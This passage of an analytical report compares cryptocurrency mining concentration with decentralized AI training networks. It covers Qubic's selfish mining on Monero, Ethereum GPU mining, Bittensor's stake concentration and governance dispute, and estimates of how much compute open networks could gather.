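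Qubic did real damage without a majority through a tactic called selfish mining. A selfish miner keeps a new block secret and tries to add more to it. When the other miners catch up, it publishes its longer chain, and their blocks become orphans. If it publishes at the same moment as a competitor, some share γ of the other miners will build on its block. The tactic raises a miner's income only if its share α of the hashrate satisfies

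α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)

Lee and Kim found that γ was close to zero, because Qubic's blocks usually reached other computers late. Qubic therefore needed more than a third of the hashrate to profit from selfish mining, but it averaged 28% in the ten periods when it was clearly mining selfishly. Monero's software lowered the difficulty after block production slowed, which helped Qubic recover part of its losses. Over the ten periods and the gaps that followed them, Qubic still earned 4% fewer blocks than it would have by mining honestly (11,045 instead of about 11,505).

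Other people lost more than Qubic did when it replaced the last 18 blocks of Monero's blockchain on 14 September 2025. The replacement invalidated 115 payments. Monero makes recipients wait ten blocks before spending what they receive, but that delay was too short to protect these payments.

The episode also gives some idea of how much it costs to attract miners. The analyst Dan Dadybayo, quoted in The Block, estimated that $7,000 to $10,000 a day would be enough for a majority. Monero's miners received about $130,000 a day. Half of that is $65,000, so the payment would be a bonus of 11% to 15%. Qubic advertised a bonus of more than 50% and never held a majority for even a day, so the estimate looks much too low. Some miners evidently put loyalty or the long-term value of their coins first, or doubted that Qubic's tokens would keep their price. They had reason to doubt it, since Lee and Kim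 report that QUBIC lost 43% of its value between 1 August and 17 October, while Monero lost 1%.

### Whether ordinary hardware was to blame

Deshe blames Monero's resistance to ASICs. If ordinary processors can mine a coin, an attacker can find plenty of them outside the network, and their owners lose little if the coin collapses, whereas a Bitcoin ASIC would become nearly worthless if Bitcoin did. However, Deshe's own figures suggest that Qubic brought only about 5% of new hashrate to Monero, so most of its power probably came from existing Monero miners who switched because Qubic paid better. ASIC owners could do the same. ASICs also wouldn't stop an attacker who is willing to lose money. A forum discussion, *Qubic attack on Monero* (2025), includes an estimate that about 40 governments could sustain an attack on Bitcoin for less than a tenth of their revenue.

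Qubic has since tried its scheme on ASIC owners. In April 2026 it switched from Monero to Dogecoin, as MEXC's *Qubic Launches Dogecoin Mining Phase 3* (2026) reported. Qubic claimed to pay 32% more than ordinary Dogecoin pools, but at the start it had only 0.086% of the hashrate, according to MetaTrader's *Qubic Launches Dogecoin Mining Phase 3*. A result from the first days is weak evidence about whether ASIC owners are harder to attract.

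Monero's users were still debating defences while the attacks went on. *Monero community input needed* sets out the quickest option, in which Monero's core team would regularly publish a checkpoint, an identifier for a recent block, through the internet's domain name system, and mining pools would reject any chain that contradicted it. The code had existed since 2014, but most of the large pools would have had to cooperate, and by the proposal's own account Monero would "without a doubt" become less decentralised. Other proposals would give less weight to blocks that arrive suspiciously late. Lee and Kim discuss such rules as possible remedies rather than as ones Monero has adopted, and warn that they counter particular tactics but leave a modest-sized network exposed. The second version of RandomX would not help, because it targets specialised chips and Qubic used ordinary ones.

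Qubic's own network became more centralised during the campaign. Monero users had been intercepting its messages, reconstructing its secret blocks and trying to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting the messages and leaving out transactions so nobody could rebuild a block in time. Lee and Kim observed that it also came to rely on a few computers to hand out work. Its miners still owned their machines but no longer had a practical way to see what they were helping to build.

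### Ethereum's graphics cards

Ethereum is the best precedent for a token that mobilises general-purpose graphics cards. Its mining puzzle, Ethash, required hardware to read from random places in a large file for every guess. Mining speed therefore depended mainly on how fast the hardware could read its memory. Graphics cards do this well, and specialised chips could do it only moderately better. The file grew steadily, to about 5 gigabytes by 2022, and cards with too little memory could no longer mine.

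Even so, Bitmain sold an ASIC for Ethereum from 2018, and in mid-2022 it released the Antminer E9, which used about 0.8 joules per million guesses. A well-tuned RTX 3070, a popular gaming card, used about 2 joules. The E9's 2.5-fold advantage matches the X9's in Monero, but the E9 came out only weeks before Ethereum stopped mining, so graphics cards remained the main hardware until the end.

Ethereum also reduced one advantage of large miners. It added a new block about every 13 seconds, so miners often found competing blocks, and those from small or poorly connected miners lost more often. Ethereum paid up to seven-eighths of the normal reward for a valid block that lost, so losing cost a small miner much less than it would have in Bitcoin.

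Miners did not have to report their hardware, but the hashrate gives a rough idea of how many cards they had. Shortly before the end, the network made about 900 × 10¹² guesses per second, and an RTX 3070 made about 60 million. If every card had been an RTX 3070, there would have been

(900 × 10¹²) / (60 × 10⁶) = 15 million

of them. Many older cards were half as fast, which would raise the number, while faster cards and ASICs would lower it. Something between 10 and 20 million seems likely. No company assembled this fleet, and much of it was in bedrooms and garages, though large mining farms ran many thousands of cards each.

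The pools were far more concentrated. In 2022 the largest, Ethermine, had somewhat under a third of the hashrate, and the three largest together had about half. Governments could influence the pools without finding the miners' cards. Sparkpool, a Chinese pool that had been the second largest, closed in September 2021 after China's crackdown, and its miners had to connect elsewhere. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where payments come from, and Ethermine apparently stopped including Tornado Cash transactions in blocks.

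On 15 September 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which people lock up coins to earn the right to add blocks. This immediately ended mining rewards of about 13,000 new coins a day, worth some $20 million. The closest substitute, Ethereum Classic, paid about half a million dollars a day, and all the miners who moved there had to share it. Most graphics cards soon earned less than their electricity cost. Owners switched them off, returned them to gaming or sold them.

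Few of these cards went into AI training, because miners had bought them for Ethash, which needed little more than 5 gigabytes of memory. Miners therefore mostly chose cards with 6 to 12 gigabytes, but Pluralis-8B required 24. Among widely used mining cards, only those at the top of the range, such as the RTX 3090, had that much, and they were probably a small percentage of the total.

The computers around the cards were even less suitable. A typical mining rig connected six or more cards to one cheap processor with a few gigabytes of ordinary memory, while Pluralis asked for 80 gigabytes. Each card used a single data lane instead of the usual sixteen, because a mining guess needs almost no communication. Mining also worked over a slow internet connection. Many of the cards came from AMD, whose AI software was well behind Nvidia's. An owner could have fixed some of this by moving the best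 cards into better computers. But no token was then paying for training on a scale comparable to mining.

Some mining companies did move into AI. CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, started as an Ethereum miner, but it built its new business on data-centre chips. It mostly carried over experience with power, cooling and large numbers of graphics chips. Ethereum shows that a token can bring millions of privately owned cards into one network, and that people buy whatever hardware earns the most reward. A token that paid for training would attract machines with more memory and faster connections, which fewer people have at home.

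### Pools that return choice to miners

Some pool designs take away the operator's power over the contents of blocks, its custody of the miners' rewards, or both.

P2Pool, a Monero mining pool, has no operator. Its members keep a second, smaller blockchain that records the near-miss guesses showing how much work each has done. Every member's software uses this record to calculate what each is owed, and when one of them finds a real block, that block includes payments to them all. Each member runs a full copy of the Monero software and chooses the transactions for its own blocks. WhatToMine listed P2Pool at 9.1% of Monero's hashrate in 2026. An earlier P2Pool for Bitcoin fell out of use, partly because many small payments take up expensive space in Bitcoin's blocks. Bob McElrath, a guest on a Bitcoin Optech podcast (2025), was working on a successor called Braidpool.

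Stratum V2 is a new version of the protocol that pools and miners use to exchange work. It encrypts the connection, which stops anyone in between from redirecting a miner's guesses, and it optionally lets miners build their own block templates. The miner sends a template to the pool, which checks that it pays the pool correctly and then credits the work as usual. The pool can still reject any template. The pool DMND, whose chief executive described the rollout to Bitcoin Optech in March 2025, is built around Stratum V2. Braiins, which helped to develop Stratum V2, has supported the encrypted connection for years, yet b10c found signs that it was using templates from AntPool's supplier. A pool can therefore adopt Stratum V2 without giving its miners any say over blocks.

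OCEAN, a Bitcoin pool that opened in 2023, pays most miners directly from each block it finds, so it does not hold their money. Its DATUM system lets miners build templates on their own computers, and miners who use it pay a lower fee. OCEAN has 2.9% of Bitcoin's hashrate, and the miners who choose their own transactions there account for at most that much, because members can also accept OCEAN's templates.

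All three designs work, but none has become the normal way to mine. Members who build their own templates have to run and maintain extra software and earn hardly any more for it. P2Pool has done best in Monero, where many users care about decentralisation for its own sake.

### Dispersed owners and central direction

Commodity hardware kept mining open to small owners for about seven years in Ethereum and at least six in Monero by reducing the advantage of specialized chips from a factor of tens of thousands to about 2.5. Governments could not cut off the supply of mining hardware without restricting ordinary computers, although Nvidia, AMD and Intel made nearly all the chips involved. Miners with cheap electricity still had an advantage in both coins.

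Mining machines had many owners, but control was concentrated because most owners let somebody else decide what their machines worked on. In Ethereum, they left that decision to a few pools in exchange for a steady income. In Monero, up to a third of the hashrate moved to Qubic, a project that was attacking Monero, because it paid miners a bonus. Qubic could pay the bonus only as long as people kept buying its token, QUBIC, but during that time it could direct thousands of machines without owning them. An open training network that pays in tokens would give the same kind of power to whoever sets the pay.

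## How concentrated token-funded AI networks are

On Bittensor, validators with more stake have more influence over everyone's pay. *Bittensor Protocol*, by Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun, examines who held that stake, using daily records of 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake, which would have let their owners determine everyone else's pay.

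### How unequal the stake is

Lui and Sun use two common measures of concentration. The Gini coefficient adds up the differences between all pairs of wallets:

G = Σ |x_i − x_j| / (2 × n² × x̄)

Here x_i is the amount in wallet i, x̄ is the average and n is the number of wallets. The sum counts each pair twice. G is 0 when all wallets hold the same amount and close to 1 when one of many holds everything. The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of the wallets' shares:

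H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²

It is 1 when one wallet holds everything and 1/n when all hold the same amount.

Empty wallets raise G but don't change H. For example, if four wallets hold 70, 10, 10 and 10 tokens, G is 0.45 and H is 0.52. Adding 96 empty wallets raises G to 0.98 but leaves H at 0.52.

In Bittensor, the average Gini coefficient for stake was 0.98, but the median Herfindahl index was only 0.089, about what eleven equal holders would produce. Most wallets therefore held almost nothing, while a dozen or so large holders shared most of the stake in a typical subnet. A group that small could easily coordinate in private, but no single member would have a majority. Lui and Sun cite an American antitrust guideline that calls a market unconcentrated if its Herfindahl index is below 0.15. Bitcoin's mining pools stood at about 0.16 on the same index in October 2026.

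Rewards were spread more evenly, especially among miners, who supplied the work. The median Gini coefficient was 0.50 for miners' rewards and 0.98 for validators'. Miners' pay correlated more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with the trust scores that validators gave them (0.1 to 0.3). Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. However, a miner's own stake does not enter the formula for its pay, and the correlation may arise because miners who earn a lot of tokens keep them as stake.

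As a remedy, Lui and Sun suggest counting each wallet's holdings only up to the 88th percentile. In their simulations, it would then have taken about 20% of wallets to form a majority. But a large holder could keep its influence by splitting its tokens among many wallets, just as a large Bitcoin miner could get around a rule that favoured small miners.

### What the wallet figures leave out

One owner may have several wallets, so the true concentration could be higher than wallet-level figures show. A validator's wallet can also include stake from thousands of backers, but the validator still decides how to score.

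The number of wallets is also misleading. Some subnets in the study had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, but *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) gives 256 as the most participants a subnet can have at once. Most wallets in the largest subnets had presumably come and gone over the two years, which would inflate the share of the top 1%. But even in daily snapshots, 1–2% of wallets could typically form a majority, or three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256.

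Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they had some interest in finding fault with Bittensor. Their data end the day before Bittensor introduced dynamic TAO (dTAO). Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide newly created tokens among the subnets. Under dTAO, each subnet has its own token, and trading in these tokens determines the subnet's income. Since November 2025, that income has depended on the net flow of TAO into the subnet, averaged over several months.

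Newer figures suggest that a few holders still dominate. Gaspar, in *State of Bittensor*, reports that in many subnets the top 20 to 50 holders held most of the circulating tokens in spring 2026. In over a third, the top 20 accounted for most of a week's trading. These unflattering figures are easier to believe because Gaspar owns a company that sells subnet data and would gain from more interest in Bittensor. They are not comparable with Lui and Sun's figures, so they cannot show whether dTAO reduced or increased concentration.

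Large investors have also built up positions across the whole network. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* reports that Yuma, a subsidiary of cryptocurrency billionaire Barry Silbert's investment company, Digital Currency Group, has reached $200 million staked. At TAO's May 2026 price, that would be roughly 12% of everything staked.

The number of subnets is also a poor measure of how many people supply computing. According to Gaspar, 67 of the 128 subnets in April 2026 were destroying at least 99% of the tokens meant for their miners, mostly because a subnet's income falls when miners sell their tokens.

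### Covenant AI leaves

Covenant AI ran three subnets on Bittensor: Templar (Subnet 3), which trained Covenant-72B; Basilica (Subnet 39), which handled computing power; and Grail (Subnet 81), which worked on reinforcement learning. On 9 April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) describes the main accusation, that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the three-person group that can change the network's software and made changes whenever he liked. Steeves, a former Google engineer, started Bittensor in 2019, according to Fortune (2025).

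Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended payments of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away the company's power to moderate its own channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete, and timed token sales to pressure the company.

The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied the next day. "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, using Bittensor's term for the payment of new tokens. He admitted selling some of his tokens in the three subnets, but said the subnets were not running at the time and the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He said he had also temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts because Dare was removing honest criticism, and that he did not know what the complaint about infrastructure meant. The Block noted that he did not address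 the claim about the three-person group.

The two accounts of the payments may describe the same event. Under the rules in force since November 2025, a large sale of a subnet's tokens reduces the subnet's income. Steeves could therefore have cut Covenant AI's payments just by selling tokens, which, as he said, required no special powers. Anyone with holdings as large as his could do the same to any subnet.

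Bittensor's own documents support Dare's complaint about the network better than the complaint about Steeves. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which develops the network, controlled software upgrades and rule changes in mid-2026. Developer documentation that Bittensor published in April 2026 says that the foundation appointed the keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, and that any two of them can act. It calls this a "centralized model" that the network has to replace. Two keyholders could therefore change the rules on payments even if Steeves alone could not. The documents do not show that he controls the other keyholders.

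The network formally had more checks in 2024. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes a Senate of the validators with the most stake, a majority of whom had to approve each proposal. Bittensor has since removed the Senate, and by mid-2026 it had no voting.

A planned replacement for this system would still leave the rules to a few dozen people. Under Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), a selected group of up to 20 people makes proposals, which two of the three Triumvirate members must approve. At most 32 large subnet owners and stakeholders then have one or two days to object, and the proposal takes effect unless at least 51% vote against it. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported in May that Steeves promised the new system for the summer, after which the foundation would dissolve. In early August, Learn Bittensor still described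 it as not yet in use.

Dare's conduct also damaged trust. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports from public transaction records that he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement. The three subnets' tokens lost as much as 40% almost at once, and TAO fell from $338 to about $262. Many users accused Dare of profiting at their expense. The sale gave him a financial reason to time the announcement carefully, but it doesn't change who holds the network's keys.

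In trying to show that Dare was ungrateful, Steeves's defenders may have strengthened part of Dare's case. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* quotes Will Squires, whose company runs three other subnets, as saying that Steeves funded Templar, wrote its first reward scheme and hired its first staff. Another subnet owner said that Steeves built the first versions of Templar and Grail and then handed them over. If they are right, Bittensor's best-known independent team began as a project of the network's co-founder.

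### What happened to the subnets

Community miners restarted all three subnets, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Steeves took charge of Subnet 3 himself. TAO Daily reported that within four days he had replaced Templar with a new system, Teutonic, and promised to train a trillion-parameter model.

In Teutonic, unlike in Covenant-72B, each miner takes the best model so far, trains it alone by any method, and submits the result. The submission replaces that model if it predicts the same test passages measurably better. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that 203 of 2,163 submissions succeeded over 70 days in the summer of 2026. The other nine-tenths added nothing to the model, whereas Covenant-72B's peers lost about 31% of their submissions.

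The finished model has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75% on MMLU, compared with 67% for Covenant-72B, which is eight times the size. It is hard to tell how much computing went into training it, because miners used whatever hardware and data they liked, possibly including text written by much stronger models. Steeves is the first of the technical report's four authors.

This design needs almost no communication between miners, but it does not combine their computing power, so each challenger must be able to train the whole model. At 12 bytes per parameter, Teutonic-I needs about 103 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one B200 instead of the eight that Covenant AI required. A trillion-parameter model would need 12 terabytes, which would require eight servers with eight B200s each. Every challenger would then need about $4 million in hardware, unless Steeves changed the method.

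Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* that Conviction, a system in which holders lock up tokens for a long time to support a team, launched in late May. Once 10% of the tokens in a subnet more than a year old back a challenger, the challenger can take over the subnet from its owner. Takeovers could begin only after the Triumvirate switched them on.

Covenant AI said it would continue elsewhere, but no later training run by the company seems to have become public. Some people who had worked on Templar moved to OpenAgents, a company that plans to pay contributors in bitcoin, according to its *OAPN #3*. Gaspar points out that Nous Research also had a Bittensor subnet and left to build its own network. Teams can therefore leave a network whose owners they distrust, but they lose the token that paid their contributors, who may not follow.

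### Who is in charge elsewhere

Nous Research's Psyche relies less on its founders' servers than most networks do. A program on the public Solana blockchain tracks each training run and assigns the work. But whoever creates a run chooses the model and the data, can restrict who joins, and can pause the run. Nous Research created the Consilience run, so it had this control.

Prime Intellect let anyone generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, but the run could not have continued without the company's own cluster.

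Gensyn's RL Swarm, an experiment that began in 2025, gave its organiser less power over the models. Home computers could join without approval, and each trained its own small model, learning partly from the answers of others. This meant there was no central model that Gensyn could have stopped, but also that the swarm did not pool its computing power to produce one large model.

| Run | Who could join | Who chose the model | Who could have stopped the run |
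|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with the hardware | Covenant AI | Covenant AI |
| Teutonic-I | Anyone with the hardware | The Subnet 3 team | The Subnet 3 team |
| Consilience | Participants Nous Research approved | Nous Research | Nous Research |
| INTELLECT-2 | Anyone with the hardware | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect |
| RL Swarm | Anyone, including home users | Gensyn offered a choice of small models | Nobody, for models on users' own machines |

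Two members of Bittensor's Triumvirate could also have ended a training run by changing the rules for paying its miners. Pluralis could have ended the Pluralis-8B run by switching off its own machines.

### Whether training would concentrate like mining

In cryptocurrency mining, both ownership of the machines and control over their work became concentrated. Control is already concentrated in decentralized training, where a single organisation directed each run that produced a large shared model. Ownership is harder to predict, but pretraining a large model seems likely to attract a few dozen well-equipped owners, while reinforcement learning is more open to small owners.

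**Electricity** should matter less than in Bitcoin, at least for data-centre chips. A server with eight B200s costs about $500,000, or $125,000 a year if it lasts four years, and draws about 14 kilowatts. A year's electricity costs about $5,500 at an industrial miner's 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and $21,000 at the American household price of 17 cents. Including the hardware, the owner with expensive electricity pays

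(125,000 + 21,000) / (125,000 + 5,500) ≈ 1.12

times as much. In the Bitcoin example from 2018, the factor was 1.6. Arnosti and Weinberg's cost model implies that if both owners still take part, the one with cheap electricity must hold at least 38% of all computing power in the Bitcoin example but only about 11% here. The prices are well established, but the model's simple contest for a fixed prize fits a training network only roughly.

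**Buying in bulk** favours large owners in training, as it does in mining, and they may also get scarce chips sooner. Small operators can partly avoid this disadvantage by renting. The network then has more participants, but a few cloud companies still own the machines. We don't know how many of Covenant-72B's peers rented, so there is little direct evidence of how large this effect is.

Bitcoin miners joined pools because their income was irregular. Bittensor pays its miners at regular intervals, so they have much less need for pools, though their income still varies with the token's price. A contest like Teutonic's could make income irregular again if most of the pay went to winners, because a challenger succeeded only about once every eight hours.

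The minimum hardware is a much greater barrier in AI training than in Bitcoin mining. A Bitcoin miner could start with one machine for about $2,000 in 2018, while contributing to Covenant-72B required a server costing 250 times as much. Victor reports another demonstration on Bittensor, in which a 176-billion-parameter model trained across just four machines or groups of machines. There is strong evidence that large models currently favour large contributors. Pluralis's method of dividing a model by layers could weaken this tendency, but nobody has used it on a public model of Covenant-72B's size.

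Adding replicas to a training run also wastes some computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a run with eight replicas needs 1.5 times the compute of a run with one. Bitcoin mining has no equivalent loss, because two machines make the same number of useful guesses whether or not they share a building.

Suppose that a network passed this saving on and paid 1.5 times as much per server to an owner who joined eight servers into one peer. In Arnosti and Weinberg's formula for economies of scale, rewards grow with hardware to the power α, and here

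α = 1 + ln(1.5) / ln(8) ≈ 1.2

which leaves room for only α / (α − 1) ≈ 6 participants. The smaller penalty measured for a 2.4-billion-parameter model, a factor of 1.25, would leave room for about ten. No network sets its pay exactly this way, and the penalty seems to shrink as models grow, so these numbers only illustrate how strong the pressure could be. Gauntlet's squared scores push in the same direction.

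**A shared training recipe** concentrates control even if ownership stays dispersed, because someone has to choose the model and the data, and often has to step in when progress stalls, as Covenant AI did. Bitcoin miners, by contrast, can follow the same rules for years without agreeing on anything new. Participants in a training run could vote on these decisions, but on a network like Bittensor the largest holders of stake would probably win. The runs so far are strong evidence that organisers keep this role, but they don't prove that a large run needs one.

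General-purpose chips work against concentration. At peak speed, a B200 server performs only about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per unit of electricity as an RTX 4090. That gap is much closer to the ones in Monero and Ethereum mining than to the one in Bitcoin mining. Limited memory does more than inefficiency to exclude consumer cards from large training runs.

The same flexibility makes it harder for a token network to keep the best chips, since their owners can rent them to any AI company. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports that the price of B200s and the value of the tokens left Templar's miners little room to improve their results. Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips as Bitmain dominates the supply of Bitcoin mining machines, though Nvidia has more competition.

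**Motives other than money** can keep small contributors in a network when the pay would not cover their costs. The size of Folding@home and the surplus of applicants for Pluralis-8B are good evidence that people would volunteer. But Folding@home gives each machine a separate task, so its size is weak evidence of how many volunteers could train one model together. Contributors may also leave if someone else pays more, as many Monero miners did when Qubic offered more.

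**Hardware that people already own** is the best reason to expect more dispersal than in Bitcoin. An RTX 4090 sold for about $1,600 when it was new, or $400 a year over four years, and uses up to 450 watts. Running it constantly for a year would cost:

| Owner | Hardware | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that buys the card | $400 | $177 | $577 |
| Household that buys the card | $400 | $670 | $1,070 |
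| Household that already has the card | — | $670 | $670 |

A household that already owns the card for gaming pays 16% more than the company, while one that has to buy the card pays 85% more. Ethereum's miners used millions of gaming cards, but few of those had enough memory for a training run like Pluralis-8B.

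## How much computing power open networks could gather

Covenant-72B, the largest permissionless run so far, used very little hardware by industry standards. On average, the peers whose work entered the model had 135 B200s between them, or about 300 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power). The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Enough chips exist to train a frontier model many times over, but an open network would have to persuade their owners to contribute them, and most would want to be paid.

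### How far behind the frontier open runs are

At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which Epoch AI put at about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models, such as Grok 4. A thousand times Covenant-72B's total is

1,000 × (4.8 × 10²³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic has since disclosed that it trains its models with much less computing power. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shared internal data on how the company's models have improved. Citing that post, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The figure includes the phases after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the disclosure.

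The two figures are compatible because they describe different models. Grok 4 was at the frontier in compute used, while the Claude models were at the frontier in capability. Kaplan's "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks these probably include Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, and uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a working figure for the first version of Fable 5. That figure is a guess, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported a complaint by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that outsiders' guesses have tended to be too high.

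A project can also be open without using strangers' machines. Marin, which publishes its code, experiments and training logs, began training a model in September 2026 on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) lists 23 billion active parameters per token and 18 trillion tokens of data, so the training would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

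| Training run | Training compute | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 |
| Marin, as planned | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | about 200 |
| Nesov's working figure for Claude Fable 5 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 600 |
| Largest models of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 1,000 |

Even with 200 times the compute, the recipe used for Covenant-72B would probably produce a weaker model than Claude. Covenant-72B follows the general design of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, while Anthropic needs so little compute partly because of training methods it keeps secret. An open network would also lose some of its compute because training many replicas is inefficient.

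The gap is wider when measured by speed. Epoch AI put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in December 2025, about 300 times slower than a large Microsoft data centre in Atlanta at 3 × 10²⁰. But Covenant-72B's total computation, spread over its 91 days, averages only 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a fifteenth of Epoch AI's figure. That figure may be the hardware's maximum speed, since the network had about 200 B200s, which could together reach 9 × 10¹⁷ using 8-bit numbers. The data centre was about 5,000 times faster than the network's average speed over the 91 days.

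### What Folding@home's volunteers could have trained

Epoch AI estimates how large open networks could become by comparing them with Folding@home, with Bitcoin and with the world's stock of AI chips. Folding@home is the most relevant to unpaid computing. It peaked in the spring of 2020, when many people joined to help with research on Covid-19. Besides the 280,000 graphics chips, Kryś and colleagues count 4.8 million ordinary processors, which did only about 6% of the work. Together they reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In 100 days at that speed, a network would perform

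(2.43 × 10¹⁸) × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or 44 times the total for Covenant-72B. Epoch AI compares this with the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3.

This estimate is too generous for the hardware of 2020. A long training run needs volunteers to stay, but the surge faded. If half of those remaining had left every month, 100 days would have produced only as much computation as 39 days at the peak. Folding@home also roughly doubles its figure by counting a graphics chip's more complicated operations as the larger number of steps an ordinary processor would need. Kryś and colleagues warn against translating the total directly into AI training, which is a very different kind of work. Most of the cards also had too little memory to hold a useful share of a large model.

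With today's best gaming cards, the same number of volunteers could do more. An RTX 4090 has a top speed of about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at the precision usual in training. Suppose that 280,000 owners ran one for 100 days and that the cards reached a fifth of their top speed, as Covenant-72B's chips did:

280,000 × (1.65 × 10¹⁴) × 0.2 × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is close to the upper limit for most Claude models of 2026. At American household prices, each owner would spend about $180 on electricity, which many hobbyists could afford. But the cards would form thousands of replicas, which would make training less efficient. If Epoch AI's rough rule for that loss is right, the resulting model would be only as good as one from an ordinary run of about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

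A training run would probably struggle to attract so many volunteers. Folding@home accepted almost any computer and offered people a way to help during a pandemic. A training run would need expensive graphics cards and fast connections, and many volunteers might see little reason to help build a model when they can download a better one. Pluralis-8B had more applicants than places, but this is weak evidence that a much larger run could find enough volunteers, because Pluralis-8B had so few places.

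### What Bitcoin's hardware is worth

Bitcoin's machines can't train anything, so Epoch AI uses their value as a measure of how much money an open network can attract. It starts from the costs that IREN, a mining company, gave investors in November 2024. For 10¹⁸ guesses per second, IREN expected to pay $18.9 million for machines. The machines would draw 15 megawatts, and each megawatt of buildings and electrical equipment would cost $750,000:

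$18.9 million + 15 × $0.75 million ≈ $30 million

Epoch AI estimated that replacing the Bitcoin network's hardware with efficient new machines would cost $28 billion, when the hashrate was about 943 × 10¹⁸ hashes per second. In October 2026 the hashrate was about 960 × 10¹⁸, so the estimate has hardly changed. Many of the machines actually in use are older and would sell for much less than new ones.

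According to Epoch AI, $30 billion would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is six times the compute used to train the largest models of 2025 and about 6,000 times that used for Covenant-72B. By IREN's figures, a $30 billion mining fleet would draw about 15 gigawatts, so AI equipment costs roughly 15 times as much per unit of power.

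Miners spent this money because they expected to earn it back. At October 2026 prices, 144 blocks a day bring them

144 × $270,000 × 365 ≈ $14 billion a year

The hardware is therefore worth about two years of rewards. If owners of AI chips wanted a similar return, a training network would have to pay billions of dollars a year before anyone built a gigawatt of capacity for it. They might accept less, because they could rent the chips to somebody else if the token failed.

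Bitcoin shows that an open network can attract tens of billions of dollars' worth of hardware, but only with a token that many people want to hold. Few cryptocurrencies other than Ethereum have attracted close to that much.

### How much of the world's stock is available

The largest of the three estimates is the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI put at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The largest data centres then held about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. The count includes AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but not gaming cards.

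The stock has grown a great deal since. It tripled during 2025, Epoch AI estimates, so two-thirds of the chips in use at the end of that year were new. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that held for all of 2026, the stock at the end of the year would be

1 + (2/3 × 2.5) ≈ 2.7

times what it was at the beginning, or about 42 million H100-equivalents. Cuofano (2026), in *The State of AI Compute*, starts from a higher count of 21.3 million at the end of 2025, which would make it 57 million.

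Most of these chips belong to a few companies that have their own uses for them. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

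The remainder is still huge compared with any open network. If the five companies own 71% of 42 million, everyone else has about 12 million. Suppose that one in a hundred of these joined an open run for 100 days and worked at a fifth of its top speed:

122,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is more than most Claude models of 2026 needed. An open network could therefore match them with a tiny share of the world's chips, even excluding those held by the five largest owners. Epoch AI thinks a significant part of the stock could be idle for long periods, but gives no estimate. Idle time is less useful if it comes in short gaps between paying jobs, because a contributor has to download the current model and catch up before its work counts. Owners who can commit their chips for months can usually rent them out instead, so the network would have to match the market rental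 price.

### Whether fast growth can continue

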